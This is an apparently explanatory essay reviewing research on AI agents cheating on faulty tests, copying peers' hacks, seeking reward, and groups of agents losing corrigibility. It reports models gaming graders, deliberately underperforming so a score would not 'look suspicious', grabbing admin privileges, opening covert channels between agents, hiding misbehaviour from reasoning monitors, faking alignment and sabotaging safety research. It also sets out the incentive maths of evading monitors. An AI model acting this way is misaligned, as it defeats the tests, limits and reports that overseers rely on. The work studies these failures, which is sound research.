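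The briefing made it reasonable for the models to assume at first that they were in a test, but it was a poor excuse for continuing to assume so after they saw evidence that the situation was real.

The fault for a model's behavior can also lie with the people who trained it. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5, and included impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure in the training of only one. Employees found the version without these tasks much more usable, and its slightly worse results on alignment tests were within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version, but now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

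## Whether agents copy rule-breaking from one another

The OpenAI agents that met on a message board broke rules together, and some gave their peers' participation as a reason. This suggests that they influenced one another, though the board may have brought together agents that were already looking for a way to cheat. Anderson raised the same doubt about the agents in the British test.

### Influence and selection

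Let $D=1$ if an agent saw others cheat and $D=0$ if it did not. Let $Y_1$ be 1 if the agent would cheat after seeing this and 0 if it would not, and let $Y_0$ be the same for an agent that had seen nothing. The difference in cheating between the two groups is then

$$E[Y_1 \mid D=1] - E[Y_0 \mid D=0] = \underbrace{E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid D=1]}_{\text{influence}} + \underbrace{E[Y_0 \mid D=1] - E[Y_0 \mid D=0]}_{\text{selection}}$$

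The selection term is the difference in cheating that would exist even if no agent had seen the board. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents are already determined to cheat, and these 100 go exploring, find the board and cheat, while the other 900 stay at their tasks. The cheating rate is then 100% among agents that found the board and zero among the rest, even though the board influenced none of them.

Criminologists have long had the same difficulty, because people choose their friends, and whatever leads someone to offend may also lead them to friends who offend. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) points out that an experimenter can remove the problem by assigning the peers. If the assignment is random, the selection term is zero on average.

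To test for copying in the OpenAI incident, researchers would give copies of one agent the same impossible tasks and randomly assign each copy to a board full of shortcuts, a board with only ordinary work, or no board. They would have to show agents the board rather than leave them to find it. They would also have to count every agent assigned to a board, including those that ignored it, because comparing only the agents that read it would reintroduce selection bias.

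### Seventeen experiments with a faulty test

Nobody has run that experiment on the incident itself, but Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School did something similar with programming problems in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). Vaid ran 17 experiments and wrote down the design and predictions of each beforehand. Each problem came with a test file in which one expected answer was wrong, so every correct program failed a test. The instructions told agents not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not finish. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

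In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code from the previous round. An automatic check usually labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it failed, so the check accepted cheats and rejected correct programs.

The study counts an agent again in every round, so its total of 20,111 agents is a count of submissions. Of these, 16,129 came from one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Four of the other five models are also OpenAI's, and the last is Claude Opus 5.5.

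In the paper, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. These figures appear to come from teams that produced their own records, where nobody assigned what each agent would see. The agents were all copies of Luna, so differences between the agents themselves don't explain the gap, but the problems differed. If a problem makes cheating more tempting, teammates working on it are more likely to cheat, and an agent that sees their cheats faces the same temptation.

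In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of agents who saw a record of honest work. The teams with clean records probably had less tempting problems. Seeing honest work is unlikely to have caused the difference, because in another experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the test raised cheating from zero to 14%.

Better evidence comes from the experiments in which Vaid planted the record and changed one feature at a time. In one of them, the record contained between zero and three accepted cheats:

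| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For Luna, one accepted cheat therefore added 52 percentage points, not 90. That is still a very large effect, and selection cannot explain it.

Vaid traced Luna's 44% cheating rate without any example to a sentence telling agents that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. The agents working alone had no peers to copy. They were told what the grader would accept and submitted it despite an explicit rule against doing so, which looks like reward-seeking.

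### Permission or method

An agent that sees a teammate's accepted cheat can infer from the label that the cheat is allowed and learn from the code how to do it. Vaid puts more weight on the permission. The labels do matter, since adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

But 68% is a high rate of copying for a cheat recorded as penalised. When an AI reviewer took over the labelling, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. These agents had seen how to cheat but had not been given permission to. In another comparison, all 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it was presented as their own earlier attempt, so attributing it to a teammate added fairly little. I suspect much of this "contagion" would occur even if agents had just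 found the code in a folder, although a shared record exposes many agents to such code at once.

Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested was more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat. That includes GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) describes a similar result from an engineer's trial. The engineer planted an approved test hack in a code repository and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied or removed the hack.

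Claude models can copy rule-breaking from other agents. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The habit mostly disappeared when the conversation ended. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This is weak evidence for the goal claim, because the agents had picked up a way of passing tests.

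### One cheater among 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted agent that cheated in every round and 64 planted agents that always submitted correct code. The remaining 191 saw six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. On the first problem, while the planted honest agents were silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

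Those figures are correct too, but the planted cheater explains little of the 11%. In a network with 191 live agents, 11% is about 21 agents, and at most six of them could have seen the planted cheat. The other 15 or more started cheating on their own. The experiment with failing teammates suggests that they may have seen correct programs fail and worked out that an honest one would not pass.

On the second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions involved cheating, although each network included a planted cheater. One bad example was therefore not enough to make cheating spread, nor was one needed for cheating to start. The rise to 30% was observed on only one programming problem.

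Vaid reports that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This gap probably overstates how much agents influence their neighbours. In the first round on the first problem, at least 15 of the 185 agents without a cheating neighbour (8%) cheated. The 2% therefore seems to include the second problem, where nobody cheated and hardly anyone had a cheating neighbour. If so, part of the gap again comes from the difference between the two problems.

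Warnings from honest agents helped, if they came in time. In the networks, they held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. In smaller teams with unlabelled records, a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18. With one cheater in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept code only after it has passed hidden tests.

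### Ideas that are easier to stop

Misaligned ideas have proved easier to contain than cheats. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread because agents that adopt them pass them on. They gave one agent on a six-agent programming team instructions containing an ideology and an urge to spread it. The ideologies ranged from whale welfare to AI supremacy over humans. To find versions that spread, they had a language model rewrite the instructions over many generations and kept the most successful.

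Concern for whale welfare spread easily among the agents. In one run, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents abandoned its programming task to design software for translating whale calls. Support for AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and two other models, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

In a second setting, agents met in pairs and then lost their memory of the conversation, so an idea could survive only in their files. If an agent carrying an idea passes it to each agent it meets with probability $p$, the idea tends to spread when each carrier meets more than $1/p$ others. Some of the evolved messages contained requests for an action, such as running an unknown installation script. Agents that had copied such a message into the file that shapes their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of attempts, so two meetings per carrier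 would be enough for it to spread. Agents that had saved it elsewhere passed it on in only 17% of attempts and would need six meetings each.

A short warning to agents about "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves" brought infection close to zero, even when the researchers evolved new messages to get past it. Some warned agents also persuaded infected agents to delete the message. On a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message, evolving messages did not produce an idea that spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

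I think incentives explain more of the contrast with Vaid than better warnings do. Vaid's agents all had an explicit rule against cheating in their instructions, and most of them broke it once they had seen an accepted cheat. Cheating helped an agent pass the tests, which it was already trying to do, and the faulty test left no honest way to pass. To adopt AI supremacy, an agent would have had to drop its work and take up a cause. A teammate's code also looks like ordinary code, while a message telling agents to copy it looks like a computer worm, and several models refused it for that reason.

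The warnings in *Mind Viruses* described the trick before the agent met it, while many of Vaid's had to counteract a grader's earlier approval of the cheat. The models also differed, so comparing the two studies doesn't show exactly how much each factor contributed. In both, researchers usually introduced the first case on purpose, which doesn't establish how often one would arise in ordinary use.

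On this evidence, the OpenAI board resembles Vaid's record more than a mind virus. Stuck agents could find methods there for getting past a test. The board therefore probably influenced agents, but the size of the effect is unknown because the agents on it were largely self-selected.

### Organisations that lose an objection

A group can also behave worse than its members without any copying. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent with an organisation of Opus 4.1 agents in different roles, giving both the same jobs. Ten of the twelve jobs were consulting briefs based on conduct that American regulators had penalised, such as discriminatory lending. The other two were programming tasks in which the cheapest or most popular solution did harm.

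The organisations did better than the single agent on the business goals but worse on ethics, which for the consulting briefs meant adherence to Anthropic's published principles for Claude. On a scale from 1 to 7, the single agent's ethics score was 2.92 points higher. Refusals, which get a perfect ethics score, explain part of this gap, but it was still 2.27 points among proposals that attempted the job. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also found the organisations' work less ethical.

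Shen and colleagues found two causes in the transcripts. Managers divided the work, and an agent with a narrow job, such as financial projections, seldom considered what the whole plan would do to people. Agents with broader roles objected, but other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. The agent that wrote the final version therefore heard mainly from agents that had cooperated. In one programming run, an agent proposed a news ranking that maximised misinformation, and a second agent approved it despite having written a more balanced one itself.

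Anderson points to hackers who deliberately exploited the same weakness. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, they had Claude split the operation into harmless-looking pieces, which they gave to other Claude agents.

The effect is not universal. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in consulting and from 0.15 to 0.01 in a hospital task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. The OpenAI models showed no comparable gap, but this is not very reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. Better training of individual models can close the gap, but not reliably.

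None of this requires a new goal. Each agent did its assigned part, and the objection got lost between them.

### When each agent would wait but the group does not

Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people oversee it, change it or switch it off. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved that corrigible agents can form a group that is not corrigible.

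They started from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which has one agent and one human. The agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for the human to decide. Acting is worth $u$ to both of them, and being off is worth 0. The human knows $u$ but sometimes makes mistakes, approving the action with probability

$$\pi(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{e^{u/\beta}+1}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. The agent is unsure of $u$, so it compares the averages $E[u]$ for acting, 0 for switching off and $E[\pi(u)\,u]$ for waiting. It is corrigible if waiting is at least as good as both alternatives. Waiting appeals to an uncertain agent because the human will usually stop a harmful action. If the agent's belief about $u$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is corrigible exactly when

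$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

An earlier paper, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), had extended the game to two agents in special cases. Agrawal and colleagues give general definitions:

- An agent is **individually corrigible** if it is willing to wait when all the other agents are off.
- A group is **corrigible** if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium, and if in every such equilibrium each agent finds waiting at least as good as its alternatives. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices that no agent can improve on by changing only its own. The definition considers only equilibria without randomised choices.

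Now let two agents' actions be worth $u_1$ and $u_2$ separately and $f(u_1,u_2)$ together. The main step of the proof is to suppose that agent 2 acts, and to ask what agent 1 can still change. It can only add its own action to agent 2's, which changes the total by

$$z = f(u_1,u_2) - u_2$$

For agent 1, switching off is then worth $E[u_2]$, acting is worth $E[u_2+z]$, and waiting is worth $E[u_2+\pi(z)\,z]$. Subtracting $E[u_2]$ from all three gives the original one-agent game with $z$ in place of $u$. So agent 1 will wait while its partner acts only if it is corrigible about $z$, whereas testing agent 1 alone checks whether it is corrigible about $u_1$.

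If the two values add up, $z$ equals $u_1$ and the tests give the same result. Agrawal and colleagues show that individual corrigibility then guarantees group corrigibility for any number of agents. If the values interact, this guarantee no longer holds. Suppose $\sigma=\beta=1$, so that an agent waits when its mean is between −0.5 and 0.5. Each agent expects its own action to be worth 0.4, so it waits when alone. But acting together brings a bonus of 0.15, so if one agent acts, the other expects to add 0.55 by acting too, and does so. Both acting is therefore an equilibrium, and the group is not corrigible.

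The paper's own example is less benign. Two agents each control an advertising campaign, under a manager who can stop either. Running both campaigns splits the budget, so together they are worth $0.4u_1+0.6u_2$. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. The table gives what agent 1 and then agent 2 expects from each pair of choices:

| Agent 1's choice | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps |
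|---|---|---|---|
| Launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other campaign is scrapped, each agent prefers asking (0.49) to launching without asking (0.48). But in the only equilibrium, both launch without asking. An agent that asks gives the manager a chance to run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money, and launching first prevents this.

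Agrawal and colleagues say that group failures are the norm when values are not additive, but this claim needs some qualification. In the example with the bonus, only agents with a mean above 0.35 change their behaviour, so a small interaction affects only agents that were already close to acting. The failure also depends on human error. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the limit $\sigma^2/2\beta$ grows without bound, and waiting is never worse than acting. The agents are also idealised. They calculate expected values and want what the human wants, which the agents on OpenAI's board plainly did not.

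The model also has the agents choose at the same time without communicating. In the advertising example, both would expect to do better if both asked, but they would need a binding agreement, not just a chance to talk. Even if agent 2 asked as promised, agent 1 would expect 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from asking.

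## How training can produce goals that nobody specified

A single agent can break the rules without another agent to copy. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues told language models to beat a chess engine. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they act, often hacked the game without any hint. Other models did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. Reasoning models that failed to win by normal play sometimes edited the board, as Brennan, Lo and Zhao recount in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026).

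The engine's only contribution was to play chess well. The models were also still trying to win, as the researchers had asked, so the study supports the claim about means but not the claim about goals.

More recent models have cheated in more elaborate ways, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An agent that wanted only to give the right answer would have had no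 reason to do this.

### How reward strengthens what came before it

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training makes whatever it did in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Take the simplest case, in which one adjustable number $\theta$ sets the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ of a single behaviour, such as searching the computer for a way around the task. An average training step changes $\theta$ in proportion to

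$$p(1-p)\,(\bar R_1 - \bar R_0)$$

where $\bar R_1$ is the average reward for attempts that include the behaviour and $\bar R_0$ is the average for attempts that don't. The behaviour becomes more common whenever $\bar R_1$ is larger. What the designers wanted does not appear in the formula, and neither does the model's reason for acting as it did. The factor $p(1-p)$ also means that a behaviour the model never tries cannot grow.

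Faulty tasks can therefore teach a bad habit even if they are rare. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Searching for a way around raises the average reward by $g$ on those tasks and lowers it by $d$ on the rest, because it wastes time. If the model can't tell the two kinds of task apart, the habit spreads when

$$fg > (1-f)\,d$$

With $g = 0.5$ and $d = 0.01$, it is enough for about 2% of tasks to be faulty. A model that can tell faulty tasks from ordinary ones may learn to search only when a task looks faulty, and its record on ordinary tasks would then contain no sign of the searching.

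Real networks do not store each behaviour in a separate parameter, so rewarding one behaviour can change others. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a game in which a familiar key usually worked but switching to a hammer was sometimes better. In one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Models that had seen the hammer often enough before reinforcement learning mostly learned when to switch. When switching was rare, however, training strengthened the old preference for the key, and the model performed worse than before.

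### What OpenAI found in its own training runs

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched millions of records from past training and tests, including the models' written reasoning. It found cases where training had rewarded the kind of behavior that later caused the attack.

In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the environment where the library was stored. It used this flaw to access the program, copied it into its submission, and received a positive reward.

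Another agent had to make a post that showed a particular update time on a social media site running on its own computer. The task was faulty because the interface provided no way to set the time. After a broad search, the agent found that its browser had full administrative privileges, gave itself the same privileges, and changed the time through another process. Training rewarded this as well.

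OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to catch them all in a very large training run. It also struggles to decide what to punish, since a hidden shortcut is sometimes what a user would want. Cheating and out-of-bounds probing became more common during training runs that contributed to the models involved in the attack. Probing was especially common when the expected tools or internet access did not work.

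The models also learned to contact one another. OpenAI trains its leading models to share work through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents improvised their own channels when the tool was switched off, and training reinforced this. Typically, one agent wrote a note to itself in shared infrastructure or left a file while testing a system, and another found it and inferred that other agents were present. In an example invented by OpenAI, an agent writes its answer to question 12 into a web address and asks for the answer to question 19.

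In the training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. A developer who tracked only the overall rate would have missed the change.

OpenAI believes that improvised contact grew out of training for sanctioned teamwork, which rewarded working with other agents. This is plausible, but the review cannot confirm it. OpenAI would have to train a similar model without the collaboration tool and see whether it still left notes for unfamiliar agents. The explanation for the increase in probing has a similar weakness, because a model that becomes more capable during training will also find more to exploit. The rewarded cases show that the mechanism operated, but not how much of the increase it caused.

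When agents tried to alter the records of their work, they were trying to deceive automated graders. OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to fool human reviewers. In the cases it found, attempts to manipulate records of tool use never changed the logs that graders and monitors saw.

### Why penalties may not be enough

Developers can punish rule-breaking when they detect it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that this often fails because monitors are imperfect. Suppose that finishing a task earns 1 point. An agent succeeds with probability $a$ if it obeys the safety rules and $b$ if it breaks them. A monitor catches violations with probability $q$, and each one caught costs $K$ points. Breaking the rules then earns more on average when

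$$b - a > qK$$

On an impossible task, $a$ is zero. If $b = 0.4$ and $K = 5$, violations lower the agent's expected reward when a monitor catches 10% of them, but raise it when the monitor catches only 5%. Further training can lower $q$ by teaching the agent to avoid detection. Brennan and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers penalised misbehaviour that was visible in models' reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

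Baum argues that an agent trained in this way will treat a safety rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what people want. He also expects such training to favour motivated reasoning, even if nobody grades the reasoning. A model that convinces itself that a forbidden step is allowed will take that step more often, and will be rewarded when it works. That would explain the one-sided arguments Mythos 5 gave for thinking that real people were part of its exercise, although Baum analyses incentives, not any particular model's training.

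### Teaching a model what its grader wants

A model whose goal is to please its grader and a model whose goal is to do the job behave the same way as long as the grader rewards good work. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, distinguished the two goals by changing a model's beliefs about its grader.

They used four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a single run of reinforcement learning. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They then invented preferences for different parties. For example, OpenAI's automatic grader might prefer list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the Python programming language, while users preferred ordinary loops. A language model turned each party's invented preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and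 textbooks.

The researchers trained one copy of o3 on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave both copies programming tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions. The documents described only the parties' preferences, never how AI models behaved, so neither copy could simply imitate an example.

The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models may not believe it or may recognise that they are being tested. When the researchers showed GPT-5.5 a conflict between a grader's preference and users' preferences, it treated the contrast as a test and wrote code in the users' style.

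The researchers had to set the grader against a rival because of a problem in their early trials. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European Union law favoured comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership endorsed the law and began to use comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose goal was to please users might copy the grader's preference because it assumed that users shared it. Teaching the model that users want the opposite rules out this explanation.

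Let $x$ be the share of programs that contain a feature, such as comprehensions, when the copy has learned that the grader wants it and the rival party wants its opposite. Let $y$ be the share for the copy that has learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x} - \ln\frac{y}{1-y}$$

Each term is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the feature appears. A positive difference means the model sided with the grader. Logits make results comparable even when a feature is already very common or very rare, since a rate of 95% has little room to rise.

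The researchers tested three programming style choices with every pairing of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) in both directions of each conflict, which took 36 copies of each version of o3. Across 14 programming tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late versions, whichever party opposed the grader. When the conflict was between two other parties, the gap changed comparatively little. Those gaps should also have grown if later versions had merely become better at absorbing documents.

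The increase was clear in two of the four tests that the researchers studied most closely. The results were mixed in the other two, and the researchers do not know why.

They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, though it needed the tool to finish its programming task. The documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks at all costs and leaders who demanded honesty, or the reverse. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

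| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In the early version, the odds that the model would break a promise were about twice as high when it believed that the grader wanted the task finished. In the late version, they were about 68 times as high. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, produced the same pattern.

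The late version was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing changed its behavior very little. But learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed it a great deal. The late version had apparently been acting as though finishing was what counted.

Its honesty in the other condition is not very reassuring either. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that reward-seeking can produce good behaviour, for example when a model decides not to cheat on a test because it expects a grader to notice. Such a model may cheat once it thinks nobody is checking.

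To test their method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had each trained to please one party. The method usually identified the right party, though it failed in three of four tests for the model trained to please users. They also tried it on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. For the one based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the one based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, notes that this agrees with Redwood's view that the Kimi model had absorbed cheating less thoroughly.

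The finding may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a researcher writing as vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a small project for a training course, and a single null result could have many causes, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes a model seek reward.

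### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as companies do more reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader will reward helps in almost every training environment. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues try to make arguments of this kind quantitative. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

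A much simpler model shows why this might happen. Suppose that training covers $E$ environments equally. Each has its own trick that works nowhere else, while working out what the grader wants works in all of them. Every success multiplies a strategy's strength by the same factor. A trick grows only when its own environment comes up, but the general strategy grows every time. If the general strategy begins with a strength $r_0$ relative to each trick, then after a total amount of training $T$ its relative strength is

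$$r = r_0\, e^{T(1 - 1/E)}$$

Suppose the general strategy starts out a thousand times weaker than each trick, and $T = 10$. With one environment, it remains a thousand times weaker. With two, it reaches about 15% of a trick's strength. With four, it is 1.8 times as strong as a trick, and with ten, about eight times as strong. The total amount of training is the same in every case.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, greater variety could make up for a lower initial probability of reward-seeking. The boundary between the two outcomes was nearly straight on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the initial probability required multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor.

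The argument is incomplete because doing what the user wants also works across many environments, so variety alone doesn't favor reward-seeking. Reward-seeking gains an advantage from tasks where the two strategies lead to different actions and the grader rewards the wrong one, as in OpenAI's broken tasks. More varied training would be safer if developers could keep such tasks rare, but they become harder to find as the number of environments grows.

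### When cheating spreads beyond the test

Learning to cheat on one kind of task can change how a model behaves elsewhere. In a 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it in programming environments that Anthropic used for its real models. The model learned to cheat, as they had expected. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users, pretending to be aligned, and trying to sabotage safety research.

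CoinRun showed that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a faultless reward. Here the reward was faulty, but only on programming tests, so the fault cannot by itself explain the sabotage. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model trained to cheat learns to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task properly. Another possibility is that the model learns to represent itself as the sort of model that cheats, which is consistent with other bad behaviour too.

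A remedy called inoculation prompting supports the second idea. During training, developers tell the model that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but it no longer defies anyone by doing so, and in experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. If the cheating itself had caused the wider misbehaviour, permitting it should not have helped. Højmark and colleagues caution that the remedy is only partial and cite later work in which undesirable behaviour still spread.

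After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would wrongly conclude that the problem was gone. Baum expects this difference from a model that can distinguish safety training from task training, because it can learn to respect the rules only in the first setting.

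### A mixture that outlasts the best single choice

Selection can also preserve behaviour that does not serve the individual agent. Brennan and colleagues consider a population of identical copies of one agent. In each generation, every copy either pursues its task or follows a rule of conduct. The environment rewards pursuing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. Only copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce.

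A single copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80% of the time. But if every copy does this, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. Its chance of surviving ten generations is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%.

Now suppose that each copy chooses the task with probability 0.8 and conduct with probability 0.2. It succeeds with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

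so it does worse than a copy that always chooses the task. Yet the population survives, because some copies make the right choice in every generation. If a fraction $x$ choose the task and each successful copy leaves $m$ descendants, the population's long-run growth rate is

$$0.8\ln(mx) + 0.2\ln\big(m(1-x)\big)$$

This is highest when $0.8/x = 0.2/(1-x)$, which gives $x = 0.8$. With $m = 2$, the population grows by about 21% per generation on average. It grows by only about 16% if 90% of copies choose the task.

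The copies in this example end up following a rule that nobody chose for them and that lowers each one's chance of success. The 20% that choose conduct are there because selection removed the populations without such copies, but an observer might explain their choice as the result of a moral goal.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that all copies face the same conditions in each generation and that failure is fatal. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a single model towards a higher average reward, and always choosing the task gives the highest average. The example applies more naturally to companies that keep some models and discard others. Brennan and colleagues found similar effects in small neural networks but do not claim that the same mechanism governs language models.

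Their model is more useful for understanding what happens when training conditions change. An agent that has learned good conduct among people may later train in a sandbox that rewards only finished tasks. Suppose it chooses each action in proportion to how often that action has been rewarded, and it starts with 100 rewards for good conduct and none for putting the task first. After ten rounds in the sandbox, it puts the task ahead of good conduct about 9% of the time, and after a hundred rounds, half the time. Longer experience of good conduct therefore takes longer to undo, but violations begin long before the agent's main tendency changes. An agent that forgets old experience is less protected. The dishonesty that Anthropic traced to business training in Claude could be an example.

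A fixed penalty for bad conduct doesn't solve the problem, because a valuable enough task will outweigh it. An absolute prohibition avoids this, but if it turns out to be mistaken, nobody can correct it through later experience.

### A goal, a habit or too much persistence

OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, and they turned to more forbidden methods the longer they worked. Perhaps they had no unusual goal and just hadn't learned when to stop. This would explain why misconduct was concentrated on impossible tasks, and why Anthropic's research model always stopped when it had an acceptable way to end a broken task.

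Persistence cannot explain the results for o3, however. Both copies of the late version had the same task, the same forbidden tool and the same reason to use it. They differed only in what they believed about the parties' preferences, yet one broke its promise in 87% of runs and the other in 9%. Persistence alone would have led both to break it equally often.

Misconduct might instead be a habit that particular contexts trigger. After the July attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. The experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues also suggest that context matters, because behavior differed between conversations and agentic work.

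A simple habit would not explain o3's behaviour either. Nothing in its earlier training had linked quotation marks or loops to the invented preferences, so the model had to apply a newly learned belief to a new task. A better explanation would be a broader habit of working out what the grader wants and providing it when a job resembles a training task. Højmark and colleagues allow for this by treating reward-seeking as something a model does in a given range of situations rather than as a fixed trait.

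Models with a lasting goal should pursue it wherever they have the chance. The drop under ChatGPT's instructions seems to count against such a goal, but a reward-seeker could also behave well there because it can infer from the instructions what its graders are likely to want. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by repeating the taught-belief experiment under ChatGPT's instructions. If the two copies still did whatever they believed the grader preferred, the goal would extend beyond settings that look like training, whereas if they behaved alike, the habit would be the better explanation.

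For now, the evidence fits a tendency to satisfy the apparent grader. This tendency is strongest in settings that resemble training, and persistence makes it more dangerous. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* similarly describes current misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like a drive to score well. The late version of o3 acted on a preference that its developers had not intended, and followed that preference when its content changed. This is enough to support the goal claim in its weaker sense, but it is much less than a stable plan for the world.

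### Standards for saying that a model has a goal

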